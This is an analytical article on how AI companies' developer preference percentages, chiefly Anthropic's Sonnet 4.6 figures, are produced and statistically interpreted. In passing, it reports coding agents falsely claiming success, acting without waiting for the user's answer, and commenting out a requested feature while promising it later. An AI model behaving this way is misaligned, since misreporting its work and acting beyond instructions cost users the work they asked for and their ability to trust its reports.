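# Developer preference surveys as evidence of AI model progress, and their limits as a measure of capability

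## What it means to say developers prefer a cheaper new model

A developer preference survey asks software developers which of two AI models they would rather work with. AI companies publish the results when they release a model, usually as a single percentage, and readers often take that percentage as a sign of how fast AI is improving. The best-known example dates from February 17, 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic reported that users in early testing preferred the new model to its predecessor, Sonnet 4.5, roughly 70% of the time, and to Claude Opus 4.5, 59% of the time. The second result is surprising because Opus 4.5 had been Anthropic's best model in November 2025 and cost two thirds more to use.

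The testers worked in Claude Code, a coding agent, which is a language model with access to a programmer's files and command line. The programmer describes a change in ordinary words. The model then reads the code, edits it, runs the tests, checks the results and tries again until it treats the job as done. Engineers call the software that gives the model its tools, files and standing instructions a harness. An agent can work on one request for a long time, so its users form opinions about much more than whether the code ran.

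Users rated Sonnet 4.6 as much less prone than Opus 4.5 to overengineering (building more than the task called for) and "laziness" (Anthropic's quotation marks), and as better at following instructions. They also reported fewer hallucinations, fewer false claims of success, and steadier follow-through on multi-step tasks. Compared with Sonnet 4.5, they noticed that the new model read the surrounding code before changing it and merged shared logic instead of copying it, which made long sessions less frustrating. Most of these reasons concern how the model works, and only the steadier follow-through comes close to evidence that Sonnet 4.6 could finish work that Opus 4.5 could not.

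Anthropic did not publish how many people took part, how it chose them, how many comparisons they made, what tasks they brought, how it handled ties, or whether participants knew which model they were using. It also isn't clear what counted as a comparison. A tester may have looked at two solutions to the same task side by side, or may have worked with each model for days and then named a favourite. *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.6* attributes a similar preference to "developers with early access", who ordinarily know that they are using the new model. A blind comparison would hide which model produced which output, but nothing in the announcement indicates that Anthropic ran one.

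The choice of comparison model also matters. By February, Opus 4.5 was no longer Anthropic's top model. Techzine's *Claude Sonnet 4.6 available* pointed out that Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 less than two weeks before Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic published no preference figure against Opus 4.6. On the page that reports the 59%, it still recommended Opus 4.6 for the deepest reasoning, such as restructuring a codebase or coordinating several agents, and for problems "where getting it just right is paramount".

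### How the claim changed in retelling

Techzine kept Anthropic's wording, writing that early adopters preferred Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 4.5 "about 70 percent of the time". Other writers reported a share of comparisons as a share of people. Zafar wrote in *Stop Paying for Opus* that 59% of developers preferred Sonnet 4.6 to Opus 4.5, and BestHub's *Can Claude Sonnet 4.6 Outperform Opus 4.5?* gave the figure as about 59% of participants.

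A preference rate is the share of comparisons in which people choose one model over another, and it can differ widely from the share of people who prefer that model. If every tester had picked Sonnet 4.6 on 59 tasks out of 100, the preference rate would be 59%, but 100% of testers would have favoured the new model. If one enthusiast had supplied half of all the comparisons and chosen Sonnet 4.6 each time, the rate could still be 59% while almost everyone else leaned towards Opus. The two shares are the same if each tester gave exactly one verdict. The phrase "of the time" suggests that testers gave more than one, though Anthropic never defined the unit.

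In *Claude Sonnet 4.6*, the blogger wowhow described "blind preference tests", which nothing in Anthropic's text supports, and left out Opus's version number. A reader in February 2026 would naturally take "Claude Opus" to mean Opus 4.6, which Anthropic still recommended over Sonnet for the hardest work.

Sankrityayan (2026), in *Claude Sonnet 4.6*, went further and reported a preference as a result, writing that the new model "outperforms" Opus 4.5 in coding and instruction following at a fifth of the price of Opus 4.6. The price comparison is out of date. Sonnet had cost a fifth as much as Opus 4.1, but it was 40% cheaper than the Opus models of February 2026, as the programmer Willison (2026) recorded on launch day in *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.6*. Whether it is also an error to go from "preferred" to "outperforms" depends on what one means by performance.

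### Tiers and prices

AI companies sell models in tiers. The flagship is a company's largest and most expensive general model, and the mid-tier model is the cheaper, faster one below it. Developers pay by the token, a fragment of text about the length of a short word, and the rate is higher for text the model writes (output) than for text it reads (input). Anthropic charged $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens for its flagship when it published *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*. Sonnet 4.6, a mid-tier model, cost $3 and $15.

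Anthropic has since added a tier above Opus. Its *Models overview* lists the current range as Haiku 5.5 (from $0.10 and $0.50), Sonnet 5.5 ($2 and $10), Opus 5.5 ($4 and $20) and Fable 5.2 ($8 and $40). Opus was the flagship line in February 2026 but strictly no longer is, although journalists still call it the flagship.

Anthropic's *Claude models explained* says the tiers differ mainly in how hard a problem each can reliably handle, and in price and speed, rather than in subject. It also warns that the price per token is a poor guide to the price of a finished task. A stronger model often needs fewer turns and less thinking to get something right, so it can end up cheaper overall.

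### Capability, propensity and usefulness

"Better" can mean several things. Capability is what a model can do with good setup and prompting. The capability ceiling is the hardest work it can complete, which may have little to do with how well it handles routine tasks. Propensity is what a model tends to do unprompted, such as overstating its success or going beyond its instructions. Usefulness is what the model is worth to a particular person for particular work, after accounting for its price and the time spent waiting for its output and checking it.

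The newsletter and software company Every tested Sonnet 4.6 on the day of release and found differences in capability, propensity and usefulness. Its staff gave the model coding tasks, a backlog of proposed code changes and a profit-and-loss statement to restructure, and it showed its capability by keeping track of the work across many steps. It then got stuck on a configuration problem that Opus solved at the first attempt, which hints at the limits of that capability, though this is only one case. Asked to plan a new homepage, it correctly requested a name for a separate working copy of the code, but showed an irritating propensity to act too soon when it began rewriting the homepage without waiting for an answer. Sonnet's lower price made it useful to Every, which was spending up to $1,000 a day to run its writing product on Opus and expected Sonnet to roughly halve the bill (at list prices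 the saving would be two fifths). One reviewer would put Sonnet into products immediately and keep Opus for their own difficult work.

A vote for Sonnet 4.6 in Anthropic's testing could have come from any of these. If testers brought mostly ordinary tasks that both models could finish, their votes would have depended on habits and convenience. They would have depended very little on how hard a problem each model could handle, which is the difference Anthropic describes between the tiers.

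### Three readings of the 59%

**Frontier performance has become cheaper.** Anthropic presented Sonnet 4.6, its mid-tier model, as able to do work in February that had needed its most expensive model in November. Dan, a tester at Every, generalized this, saying that whatever Opus can do today, Sonnet will do in six months for less. The test scores in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report on the model, fit this account fairly well. On SWE-bench Verified, a fixed set of real software engineering tasks, Sonnet 4.6 scored 79.6% and Opus 4.5 scored 80.9%. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, they scored 59.1% and 59.8%. Outside coding, Sonnet 4.6 was often well ahead, scoring 58.3% against 37.6% on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2.

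None of this requires Sonnet 4.6 to do anything new. Anthropic states in the same document that Sonnet 4.6 is "not a frontier model", meaning that it does not broadly advance what the best AI systems can do. Lowering the price of an existing capability is progress, but of a different kind from making the best systems more capable.

It is less certain that the cost of doing the work fell as much as the price per token. In early measurements collected in thezvi's blog post *Claude Sonnet 4.6 Gives You Flexibility*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis found that Sonnet 4.6 used so many more tokens than its predecessor that it was close to Opus 4.6 in cost as well as performance. The ARC Prize team spent about as much on Sonnet 4.6 as on Opus 4.6 and got lower scores. Anthropic staff suspected that this result was due to the team's very large thinking budget, nearly all of which the model had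 used.

**The new model is more pleasant to use on ordinary work but no more capable.** The coding scores support this reading as much as the other one. Testers preferred Sonnet 4.6 in a coding tool, though it scored slightly below Opus 4.5, the model they had rejected, on both of those coding tests. Unless their own tasks differed a lot from the tests, they must have preferred it for some other reason than the share of problems it solved, probably one of those they gave. This reading is hard to extend beyond coding, because Sonnet 4.6 led Opus 4.5 by 20 points on ARC-AGI-2.

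Not everyone found Sonnet 4.6 more pleasant to use. Petr Baudis, a user quoted by thezvi, ran nearly all his work on it for five days and barely noticed a difference from Opus. Others reported long, fruitless attempts, careless mistakes and too many tool calls. One said it spent ten minutes on a bug, then fixed it in two lines after being interrupted. Another said it commented out a feature it had been told to build and promised to do it later. These faults are similar to those that Anthropic's testers said had lessened. Thezvi's respondents were self-selected and were mostly comparing the model with Opus 4.6, so their reports do not refute the 59% figure, but they make it likely that a different group of testers would have produced a different number.

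The figure is mainly marketing, because Anthropic picked the opponent, the testers and the measure, and then decided whether to publish. The praise on its product pages is also hard to take literally. Its page for *Claude Sonnet 5.5* still describes Sonnet 4.5 as the best model in the world for agents, coding and computer use. Anthropic used almost exactly the same words to launch Opus 4.5, which came two months after Sonnet 4.5 according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 arrives with Anthropic cutting prices by two-thirds*. The Sonnet 4.6 launch also included endorsements from corporate customers, which thezvi treated as a genre, grading the set "a solid B+, maybe A-".

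A 59% preference is modest for an advertisement, and a few paragraphs later Anthropic recommends Opus for customers' hardest problems, which suggests it was not intent only on selling Sonnet. The figure could still be accurate but selected, and outsiders cannot know how many comparisons Anthropic ran and did not publish.

Each explanation implies a different pattern of results. If frontier capability has become cheaper, a new mid-tier model should match the old flagship on hard tasks, whether software or experts grade the work. If new models have improved mostly in how they interact with developers, developers should prefer them by more than the measured difference in results would explain, and that preference should weaken as tasks get harder. If the preference comes mostly from marketing, it should fade when independent testers hide the models' names. More than one explanation could be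 partly true, and different ones could apply to different models.

### Later mid-tier launches

Anthropic made the same argument twice more in 2026, with different evidence. On June 30, it announced Sonnet 5 and described its performance as close to that of Opus 4.8 at a lower price. Axios' *Anthropic debuts Sonnet 5 for everyday work* (2026) identified Opus 4.8 as the company's most advanced widely available model at the time. The announcement included testers' impressions (the model finished tasks on which earlier Sonnets had stopped short, and checked its work unasked) but no preference percentage. It relied mainly on static benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with automatic scoring. The Decoder reported that Sonnet 5 scored 63.2% on the coding test SWE-bench Pro, against 58.1% for Sonnet 4.6 and 69.2% for Opus 4.8. On that test, "close" meant that Sonnet 5 had made up a little under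 half of the gap between Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 5 again stated that the model did not advance the company's capability frontier.

Benchmarks have an advantage over the 59% figure because people can catch mistakes in them. On the day of the Sonnet 5 launch, Anthropic replaced a chart of web-search results because the chart used a simpler method than the company's standard one and understated the model's score. Nobody outside the company could similarly correct the Sonnet 4.6 preference figures, because Anthropic never described how it arrived at them.

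Sonnet 5.5, the mid-tier model released on September 28, beat Opus 5.5 on one benchmark and nearly matched it on another. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the cyber limits*, reported that it scored 70.6% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, against 66.4% for Opus 5.5 at its highest effort setting (effort controls how much work a model puts into a task) and 10.3% for Sonnet 5. On GDPval-AA, a test of office and professional work across 44 occupations, Sonnet 5.5 scored 1,844, Opus 5.5 1,846 and Sonnet 5 1,449. These are relative ratings, like those of chess players, and Anthropic's February scores came from an earlier version of the test, so they are not comparable with the September ones.

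Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026) still recommends Opus 5.5 for complex work that needs careful judgement, and Sonnet 5.5 for "well-scoped everyday tasks". An outside measurement from the same week gives some support for this advice. In Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026), which used an older version of the test and one harness for all models, Opus 5.5 led with 87.64% to Sonnet's 83.15%. Sonnet also used more than twice as many tokens, so it cost $0.63 per test compared with $0.50 for Opus, despite its lower list price. Effort settings account for some of this. Help Net Security's *Claude Sonnet 5.5 gets faster without a price hike* reports that Sonnet 5.5 costs less per task than Opus 5.5 at low effort and about the same at high effort.

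Six days before the Sonnet 5.5 launch, Anthropic had played down a similar result. Opus 5.5 had just beaten the more expensive Fable 5.1 by 66.4% to 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0. But according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic「Claude Opus 5.5」発表、Fable 5.1並みの性能 運用コストはOpus 5比40%減* (2026), the company said that small differences in benchmark scores no longer reliably match differences in real use, and that the two models were closer in practice than their scores implied.

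## What a preference percentage says, and what it leaves out

Anthropic compared Sonnet 4.6 with two older models but published no figure for those two against each other. A reader can estimate that figure from the 70% and the 59% if developers' preferences are consistent enough to place all three models on a single scale. The best-known public rankings of AI models use the same method and rely on the same assumption.

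### From percentages to a scale

A model that people choose 70% of the time has odds of 70 to 30, or 2.33, of winning a comparison. In *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) describe Good's 1955 proposal that odds should multiply. If A's odds of beating B are 2 and B's odds of beating C are 3, A's odds of beating C should be 6.

Now pick any model as a reference, and define every other model's strength as the natural logarithm of its odds of beating the reference. Suppose model A has strength a and model B has strength b. A's odds against the reference are e^a, and the reference's odds against B are 1/e^b. Multiplying them gives A's odds against B, which are e^a / e^b. To turn odds into a probability, divide them by one plus themselves:

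p = e^a / (e^a + e^b)

This is the Bradley–Terry model, where p is the probability that someone chooses A over B. p depends only on the difference a − b, so adding the same amount to every strength doesn't change it. Ernst Zermelo published the formula in 1928 for chess, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952.

Elo points, the units of chess ratings, express the same difference on another scale. The gap in points is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of the odds of being preferred. A preference rate of 50% is a gap of zero, 59% is about 63 points and 70% is about 147. Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote between two anonymous answers, displays its scores in a similar form. It sets the scale by assigning 1,114 points to one older model, Mixtral 8x7B, so only the gaps between scores can be interpreted.

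If preferences do fit one scale, Opus 4.5 was 147 − 63 = 84 points above Sonnet 4.5, and developers would have chosen it about 62% of the time. A more intuitive way to get the same number is to compare each of the older models with Sonnet 4.6 and count only the rounds in which one of them wins and the other loses. Opus wins and Sonnet 4.5 loses in 0.41 × 0.70 = 28.7% of rounds, and the reverse happens in 0.30 × 0.59 = 17.7%. Opus therefore wins 28.7 of every 46.4 rounds that count, or 62%. The main rival to Bradley–Terry, the Thurstone–Mosteller model, uses a normal curve instead and also gives 62%, so the result doesn't depend much on the exact formula.

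On this scale, the step from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 was nearly twice as large as the step from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5. This result reflects developers' choices in one coding tool, and it depends on the developers and their tasks being similar in both of Anthropic's comparisons.

### When one scale does not fit

Under the Bradley–Terry model, if most people prefer A to B and B to C, most must also prefer A to C, but real votes sometimes violate this. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (Gharat, Karamchandani and Nair, 2026) found a cycle in Chatbot Arena's votes on tasks involving images. Gemini 2.0 Flash beat Gemini 1.5 Pro, which beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which beat Gemini 2.0 Flash. The paper reports that such violations are quite common, though some are probably due to chance, since the less preferred of two closely matched models can win more votes in a finite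 sample. Every dataset in the paper had one model that beat every other head to head, so it was still possible to name a best model where a full ranking made no sense.

Cycles can arise when people judge different pairs on different grounds, as *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) points out. A developer might prefer A to B because it is more accurate, B to C because it is briefer, and C to A because it is faster. Cycles can also appear when every individual is consistent. Suppose a third of developers rank three models A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. A Bradley–Terry fit would give all three models the same strength and predict an even split for every pair, when the actual split is two to one. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) applies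 the same reasoning to repeated choices by language models, where a single ranking can conceal several stable ones.

The 62% estimate gets nearly all its precision from the assumption of a single scale. If each developer ranks the three Claude models consistently, but rankings can vary in any way between developers, the two published figures are compatible with anywhere from 11% to 100% of developers preferring Opus 4.5 to Sonnet 4.5. The minimum is 11% because 41% prefer Opus 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 and 70% prefer Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 4.5. These add up to 111%, so at least 11% must hold both preferences.

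The model still produces scores when the data break the assumption. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that the usual procedure finds the single-scale approximation closest to the true preferences, with more weight on pairs that people compared more often. A platform could therefore change its scores by showing some pairs more often, even if nobody's preferences changed.

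Votes on pairs of answers are also poor evidence of which users disagree with each other. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, such votes cannot identify hidden groups of users, and doing so would require rankings of three or more answers. An organiser who records each voter's job or experience can at least break down the votes by those characteristics.

A single head-to-head result like 59% requires none of these methods, because it is the share of choices that went to one model. Readers need to know how many choices were counted and where they came from.

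### Sampling error

Another batch of comparisons by Anthropic's testers would have given a slightly different percentage. The standard error measures how much such percentages vary from batch to batch. For a preference rate p and n independent comparisons, it is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the result. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), written at Anthropic, gives these formulas for benchmark scores, and they work equally well for preference rates.

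With 100 independent comparisons, a result of 59% has an interval of about 49% to 69%, so the testers may have had no preference. With 400, the interval narrows to about 54% to 64%. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) gives a rule of thumb for the number of votes needed to detect a real preference nine times out of ten, which is 2.63 divided by the square of the true rate's distance from one half. A true rate of 70% needs about 66 votes, and 59% needs about 325. With only 100 votes, a survey would miss a real 59% preference more often than not, so an inconclusive result doesn't mean that two models are equally good.

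Close contests seem common in coding. On BigCodeArena, people run code from two anonymous models and vote. Lee found that 41% of model pairs there were within 10 points of even. Among heavily sampled pairs on Chatbot Arena, the share was 17.6%.

Very large samples don't always settle a ranking either. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) searched Chatbot Arena's data for the most influential votes and found that removing just 0.003% of all votes could change which model came first. This is a worst case, because random error would rarely hit exactly those votes, but a lead that depends on so few votes is weak evidence that people prefer the top model.

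### Many votes from few people

All of these intervals are valid only if the comparisons are independent, which they aren't if the same person makes many of them. A developer who dislikes long explanations will probably vote against the wordier model repeatedly, so the twentieth vote adds little information to the first few. The within-person correlation, usually written ρ, measures this similarity. It is 0 if a person's votes are no more alike than strangers' votes and 1 if they are all the same.

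The usual correction is the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of comparisons per person and ρ is the correlation between them. Dividing the total number of comparisons by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent comparisons. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies this correction to safety tests built from groups of similar prompts, and notes that even modest clustering has a large effect.

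Suppose 20 developers make 20 comparisons each, and comparisons by the same developer have a correlation of 0.2. The design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8, so the 400 comparisons are worth about 83 independent ones. The table shows this case and others, all with illustrative numbers.

| Who made the comparisons | Within-person correlation | Worth in independent comparisons | 95% interval around 59% |
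|---|---|---|---|
| 400 developers, 1 each | none | 400 | 54% to 64% |
| 100 developers, 4 each | 0.2 | 250 | 53% to 65% |
| 20 developers, 20 each | 0.05 | 205 | 52% to 66% |
| 20 developers, 20 each | 0.2 | 83 | 48% to 70% |

Asking the 20 developers for more votes would barely help. If the correlation between one developer's votes is ρ, those votes can never count as more than 1/ρ independent ones. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) uses the same limit for repeated ratings by a language model. At a correlation of 0.2, the limit is five independent votes per developer, or 100 for the whole group, and the interval would still include 50% however many votes they cast. Excluding 50% would require recruiting more developers.

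Nobody outside Anthropic knows the right correlation for its testers. In the 20-by-20 example, the interval reaches 50% once ρ passes about 0.13. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) calls it an open question whether the substantial correlations found in other human surveys also occur when people compare AI outputs. Lee found almost no clustering on Chatbot Arena, but was looking at votes on the same prompt, and visitors rarely reuse prompts. Miller found that allowing for clustering tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test that asks several questions about each passage.

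*GYROval* (2026) notes that the software statisticians normally use to correct for clustering tends to give intervals that are too narrow when there are fewer than about 50 clusters. With 11 to 20 clusters, a test meant to give a false positive 5% of the time gives one 8% to 12% of the time.

Anthropic may have collected tens of thousands of comparisons from thousands of people, in which case sampling error is a minor worry. Even in the worst case in the table, the 70% figure would have an interval of about 60% to 80%, which is still above 50%. Whether the 59% figure is reliably above 50% depends on how many comparisons were collected and how many people made them.

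### Whose votes, and on which tasks

Heavy users can also make a preference rate favor one model when most developers prefer the other. Suppose four developers make 60 comparisons each and choose the new model 70% of the time, while six others make 20 each and choose it 37% of the time. The new model wins about 212 of the 360 comparisons, or 59%, though six of the ten developers prefer the old one. Averaging the ten personal rates, so that everyone counts equally, gives 50%.

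Each of these figures is useful for a different decision. A company forecasting demand might care most about the 59%, since heavy users account for most of the usage. A manager choosing one tool for a team of ten would want to know about the six. The gap between the figures is also a reason for caution, because people who enjoy a new model may use it more and so cast more votes for it.

The mix of tasks can mislead in the same way. Suppose 90% of the testers' tasks are routine and the new model wins 63% of comparisons on those. It could win only 23% of comparisons on the hard 10% and still reach 59% overall (0.9 × 63% + 0.1 × 23%). With the same win rates on each kind of task, the overall rate would fall to 51% for developers whose work is 30% hard. If half the work were hard, it would fall to 43%, and the old model would be the favourite.

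In practice, preferences vary with the task. *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) put pairs of anonymous code suggestions into developers' own editors and compared ten models' win rates on different kinds of work. Switching from algorithm problems to building websites and their servers changed 31% of the win rates by more than about 17 percentage points. Switching from Python to other languages changed only about 7% of them by that much. *BIGCODEARENA* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found that o3-mini and o1-mini dominated in Python, Java and C++, while Gemini 2.0 Pro had the highest win rate in Rust.

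A company could reduce this variation by giving everyone the same carefully chosen tasks. Lee found that preferences varied about a third less from prompt to prompt on MT-Bench, a fixed set of questions, than on Chatbot Arena, where visitors ask whatever they like. But the result then applies to a narrower range of work.

The task mix causes a more basic problem for anyone using preferences to track AI progress. A preference rate describes typical performance on the tasks people happened to bring, and the tasks that would reveal a higher capability ceiling may be too rare in everyday work to affect it much. For example, a new model might be no better than the old one on 98% of tasks but able to do the remaining 2%, which the old one cannot do at all. Even if developers always chose the new model on that 2%, its overall preference rate would be 51%. By Lee's rule, detecting this would take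 about 26,000 independent votes, so a preference survey of normal size would be too small to detect the advance, even if it were the most important of the year.

The rate at which developers prefer a new model, whether high or near 50%, doesn't show whether the model can do harder tasks than its predecessor. To learn that from preferences, a surveyor would have to choose hard tasks beforehand and report the results for them separately.

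### What goes into a single vote

A vote records which model someone preferred, but not by how much. Suppose that in 59 of 100 comparisons the new model saves a developer five minutes relative to the old one, and in the other 41 it takes 20 minutes longer. The developer would choose the new model 59% of the time but lose almost nine hours by using it for all 100 tasks.

Converting the percentage to Elo points still shows only how consistently people choose one model, not how much better it is. If two models were identical except that one always finished a second sooner, and everyone noticed, the faster one might win every comparison, and the Elo gap would be infinite.

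In *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, Aiyer and Shao (2026) analyse the problem mathematically for users and tasks that differ. The Bradley–Terry curve flattens at the extremes, so a huge advantage on one task raises the win rate only a little more than a large one does. A model can therefore have the higher win rate across many people and tasks but the lower average value. They cite a proof that if each user votes only once, no number of users is enough to recover average value.

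One proposed way to measure the strength of a preference is to have the same person compare the same two models on the same task several times. Someone who picks one model nine times out of ten has a stronger preference than someone who picks it six times. In principle, a few repetitions are enough, but existing data rarely contain them. Chatbot Arena's dataset of January 2024 had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each. Having so few votes per person helps avoid clustered votes, but is nearly useless for measuring how strongly anyone prefers a model. A company survey could more simply ask testers how much better the preferred model was.

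Each vote also combines a judgement of correctness with others, which can include speed, length, tone and cost, so developers can prefer a model that solves fewer problems. Suppose that, out of 100 tasks, both models solve 72 and both fail 8, while the new model alone solves 8 and the old one alone solves 12. The old model has then solved 84 and the new one 80. Suppose also that developers always choose the model that solved the task when only one did. If they favour the new model in 51 of the other 80 tasks, perhaps because its explanations are shorter, its preference rate is 59%.

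This assumes that voters can always recognise a correct solution, but Zhuo and colleagues cite several studies in which people often misjudged whether code was correct when they didn't run it.

A survey can separate some of these factors. Copilot Arena and BigCodeArena both hold back the faster answer until the slower one is ready, so that waiting time doesn't affect the choice. BigCodeArena also lets people judge correctness, efficiency, maintainability and other qualities separately. They can also vote that both answers are bad, which matters because someone can prefer one useless answer to another.

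A preference percentage also depends on how ties are counted. If 200 comparisons produce 100 ties, 59 wins for the new model and 41 for the old one, dropping the ties gives the new model 59%. Counting each tie as half a win for each model, which is roughly what Chatbot Arena does, gives it 54.5% and cuts its lead from 63 Elo points to about 31.

Supporters of preference figures can reply that buyers want to know about this combination, because developers have to live with a model's speed and verbosity as well as its correctness. Developers are also better placed than a benchmark designer to decide how much each should count. Chi and colleagues add that voters can give credit for code that is slightly wrong but still useful, which an automatic test would fail.

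This is a good argument for buyers whose work, patience and budget resemble the testers'. It is weaker if the testers didn't pay what buyers would. If Anthropic let its early users try both models for free, for instance, price had no effect on the 59%, and Sonnet may be more attractive to paying customers than the figure suggests. The argument also doesn't show whether AI systems have become more capable, because a model can gain votes by being quicker or less wordy. Chi and colleagues themselves say that preference should not be the "sole defining metric" of a model's quality.

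### What a published figure should include

Miller recommends publishing the number of questions, the number of clusters and the standard error beside every benchmark score. A preference figure needs the equivalents, along with some facts about the people and the contest:

- the number of comparisons and of people, and how unevenly the comparisons were spread among them
- the share of people who preferred each model, as well as the share of comparisons
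- a 95% interval that allows for several votes from the same person
- how the company found the testers, and which models they were already using
- whether a comparison meant two answers to the same task or a general impression after days of use
- whether testers knew which model was which, and whether the order was random
- the kinds of task, with a separate result for those that someone had marked as hard before the test began
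- the number of ties and "both bad" votes, and how the company counted them
- each model's settings and harness, the waiting times, and who paid
- any other comparisons the company ran, and whether it fixed the number of votes in advance or stopped when it liked the result

A company could fit most of this into a short paragraph, as in this invented example: "We recruited 100 professional developers at random from our existing customers and paid for their usage. Each made four comparisons on their own tasks, with model names hidden and the order random. They chose the new model in 236 of 400 comparisons (59%, with a 95% interval of 53% to 65% after allowing for repeated votes by the same developer). This excludes 90 ties, which we replaced with new tasks. Fifty-seven developers chose the new model more often, 31 chose the old one more often, and 12 were evenly split. They chose the new model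 on nine of the 40 tasks they had marked as hard beforehand."

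## Company launch figures and industry questionnaires

Published preference data usually come with little detail and take two main forms. AI companies report what testers thought of a new model when they release it. These launch figures can compare two models directly, but they come from the company selling the models. Questionnaires usually come from other organizations, such as survey firms, websites and news outlets. These organizations ask developers which AI products they use or would like to use, but rarely which of two outputs is better.

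### Early access

Companies often let selected customers try a model before its release. Anthropic's *Behind the model launch* (2026) describes how this worked for Claude Opus 4.6, which a small group of customers received days before the public. They tried it on their own work to find out what it did well, where it failed, and whether they could offer it to their users on launch day. Anthropic used their feedback to decide which version to release.

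Four companies described their testing. Harvey, which makes AI software for lawyers, ran its own benchmark of legal work and had experienced lawyers try the model. Engineers at Shopify, the online-shop company, put it into planning routines they had already built around Claude. Lovable, which lets people build apps by describing them, combined benchmarks with what its engineers call "vibe checks", building something to get a feel for the model's strengths. At bolt.new, another app builder, testers kept their early impressions to themselves to avoid biasing one another.

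This precaution keeps opinions independent, but it doesn't make the test blind, because everyone knew they were using Anthropic's newest model. Some had been looking forward to it, including Lovable's engineering lead, who compared the experience to Christmas.

All four companies started with their hardest problems, so their reports are better evidence of the most a model can do than a preference rate from everyday work. A developer at bolt.new had a bug that the previous model had tried and failed to fix at least five times, and Opus 4.6 diagnosed it on its first attempt.

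Choosing problems because the old model failed on them favours the new one. Suppose the old model had a one-in-five chance of fixing a certain bug on each attempt. It would fail five times in a row about a third of the time, and it would still have a one-in-five chance of succeeding on the sixth attempt. If several companies brought many such bugs, the new model would fix a few at the first attempt even if it were no better than the old one. To find out what the new model has become worse at, testers also need tasks that the old model handled well.

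Testers' reactions also depend on taste, and one may welcome additions that another considers overengineering. Paulo Arruda, an engineer at Shopify, asked Opus 4.6 to move something to a different menu item and was delighted when it added many details that nobody had requested. Eight days after publishing this story, Anthropic reported that users liked Sonnet 4.6 partly because it was less prone to overengineering than Opus 4.5.

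Anthropic's account gives scores and quotations but no preference rate. The people quoted work for customers that build on Claude, and their comments appeared in Anthropic's own publicity. Anthropic acknowledges that some feedback was negative but quotes none of it. Feedback also changes the model before release, so an opinion from the first days of testing may be about a slightly different model from the one on sale.

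### OpenAI's side-by-side comparisons

OpenAI published preference percentages at three launches in 2025. In January, it reported that expert testers preferred answers from o3-mini, a small reasoning model, to those from its predecessor, o1-mini, 56% of the time. In April, it said paid graders chose GPT-4.1's websites over GPT-4o's 80% of the time. In August, it said testers preferred GPT-5 to o3 in 70% of side-by-side comparisons of front-end code, which produces the part of an application that users see.

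The unit is clearer in OpenAI's figures than in Anthropic's 59%, because OpenAI's raters compared two outputs. But the April and August results cover a narrow kind of work. Someone looking at a website can judge its layout and try its buttons, but will learn little about whether the code behind it is secure or easy to change. Each time, OpenAI roughly described the raters but didn't say how many there were, how many comparisons they made, or whether they knew which model produced which output. By Lee's rule of thumb, detecting a true preference rate of 56% takes about 730 votes, while detecting a rate of 80% takes about 29.

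The o3-mini announcement is the most informative of the three because it also reported 39% fewer major errors than o1-mini on difficult real-world questions. A large improvement in reliability can produce only a small preference. Suppose o1-mini made major errors in 20 of every 100 answers and o3-mini in about 12. If testers always preferred an answer without a major error to one with a major error, and otherwise split evenly, they would choose o3-mini only about 54% of the time.

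### Ratings inside the tool

Companies can also ask for opinions while people work. Claude Code sometimes asks users how Claude is doing in the current session. According to the documentation, they can answer bad, fine or good, or dismiss the question. This is an easy way to hear from ordinary users rather than invited testers, though only from those who choose to answer.

Each rating covers a single model rather than a comparison between two. Comparing two models' average ratings can therefore mislead if people use the models for different tasks. Developers who save their hardest problems for the flagship may give it more bad ratings than the mid-tier model, even if the flagship would have done better on the same tasks. A company could avoid this by assigning models to sessions at random, but customers who paid for a particular model might reasonably object.

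### What the questionnaires ask

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, runs one of the largest questionnaires. Stack Overflow (2026) received 30,903 responses from 169 countries to a survey with 103 questions. Many respondents skipped some questions, and fewer than half (14,428) gave their overall attitude to AI tools.

An earlier edition of Stack Overflow's survey asked which models people had used for development work in the past year and which they would like to use in the next, according to a copy of its data on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets. In the 2026 survey, respondents had used Anthropic's and OpenAI's models about equally (75% and 74%), but 49% wanted to use Anthropic's in 2027 and 32% wanted to use OpenAI's, according to the Japanese trade publication @IT's *PythonでもSQLでもない、2026年「最も使う言語」 Stack Overflow調査が映す“定番回帰”とAIとの距離感*.

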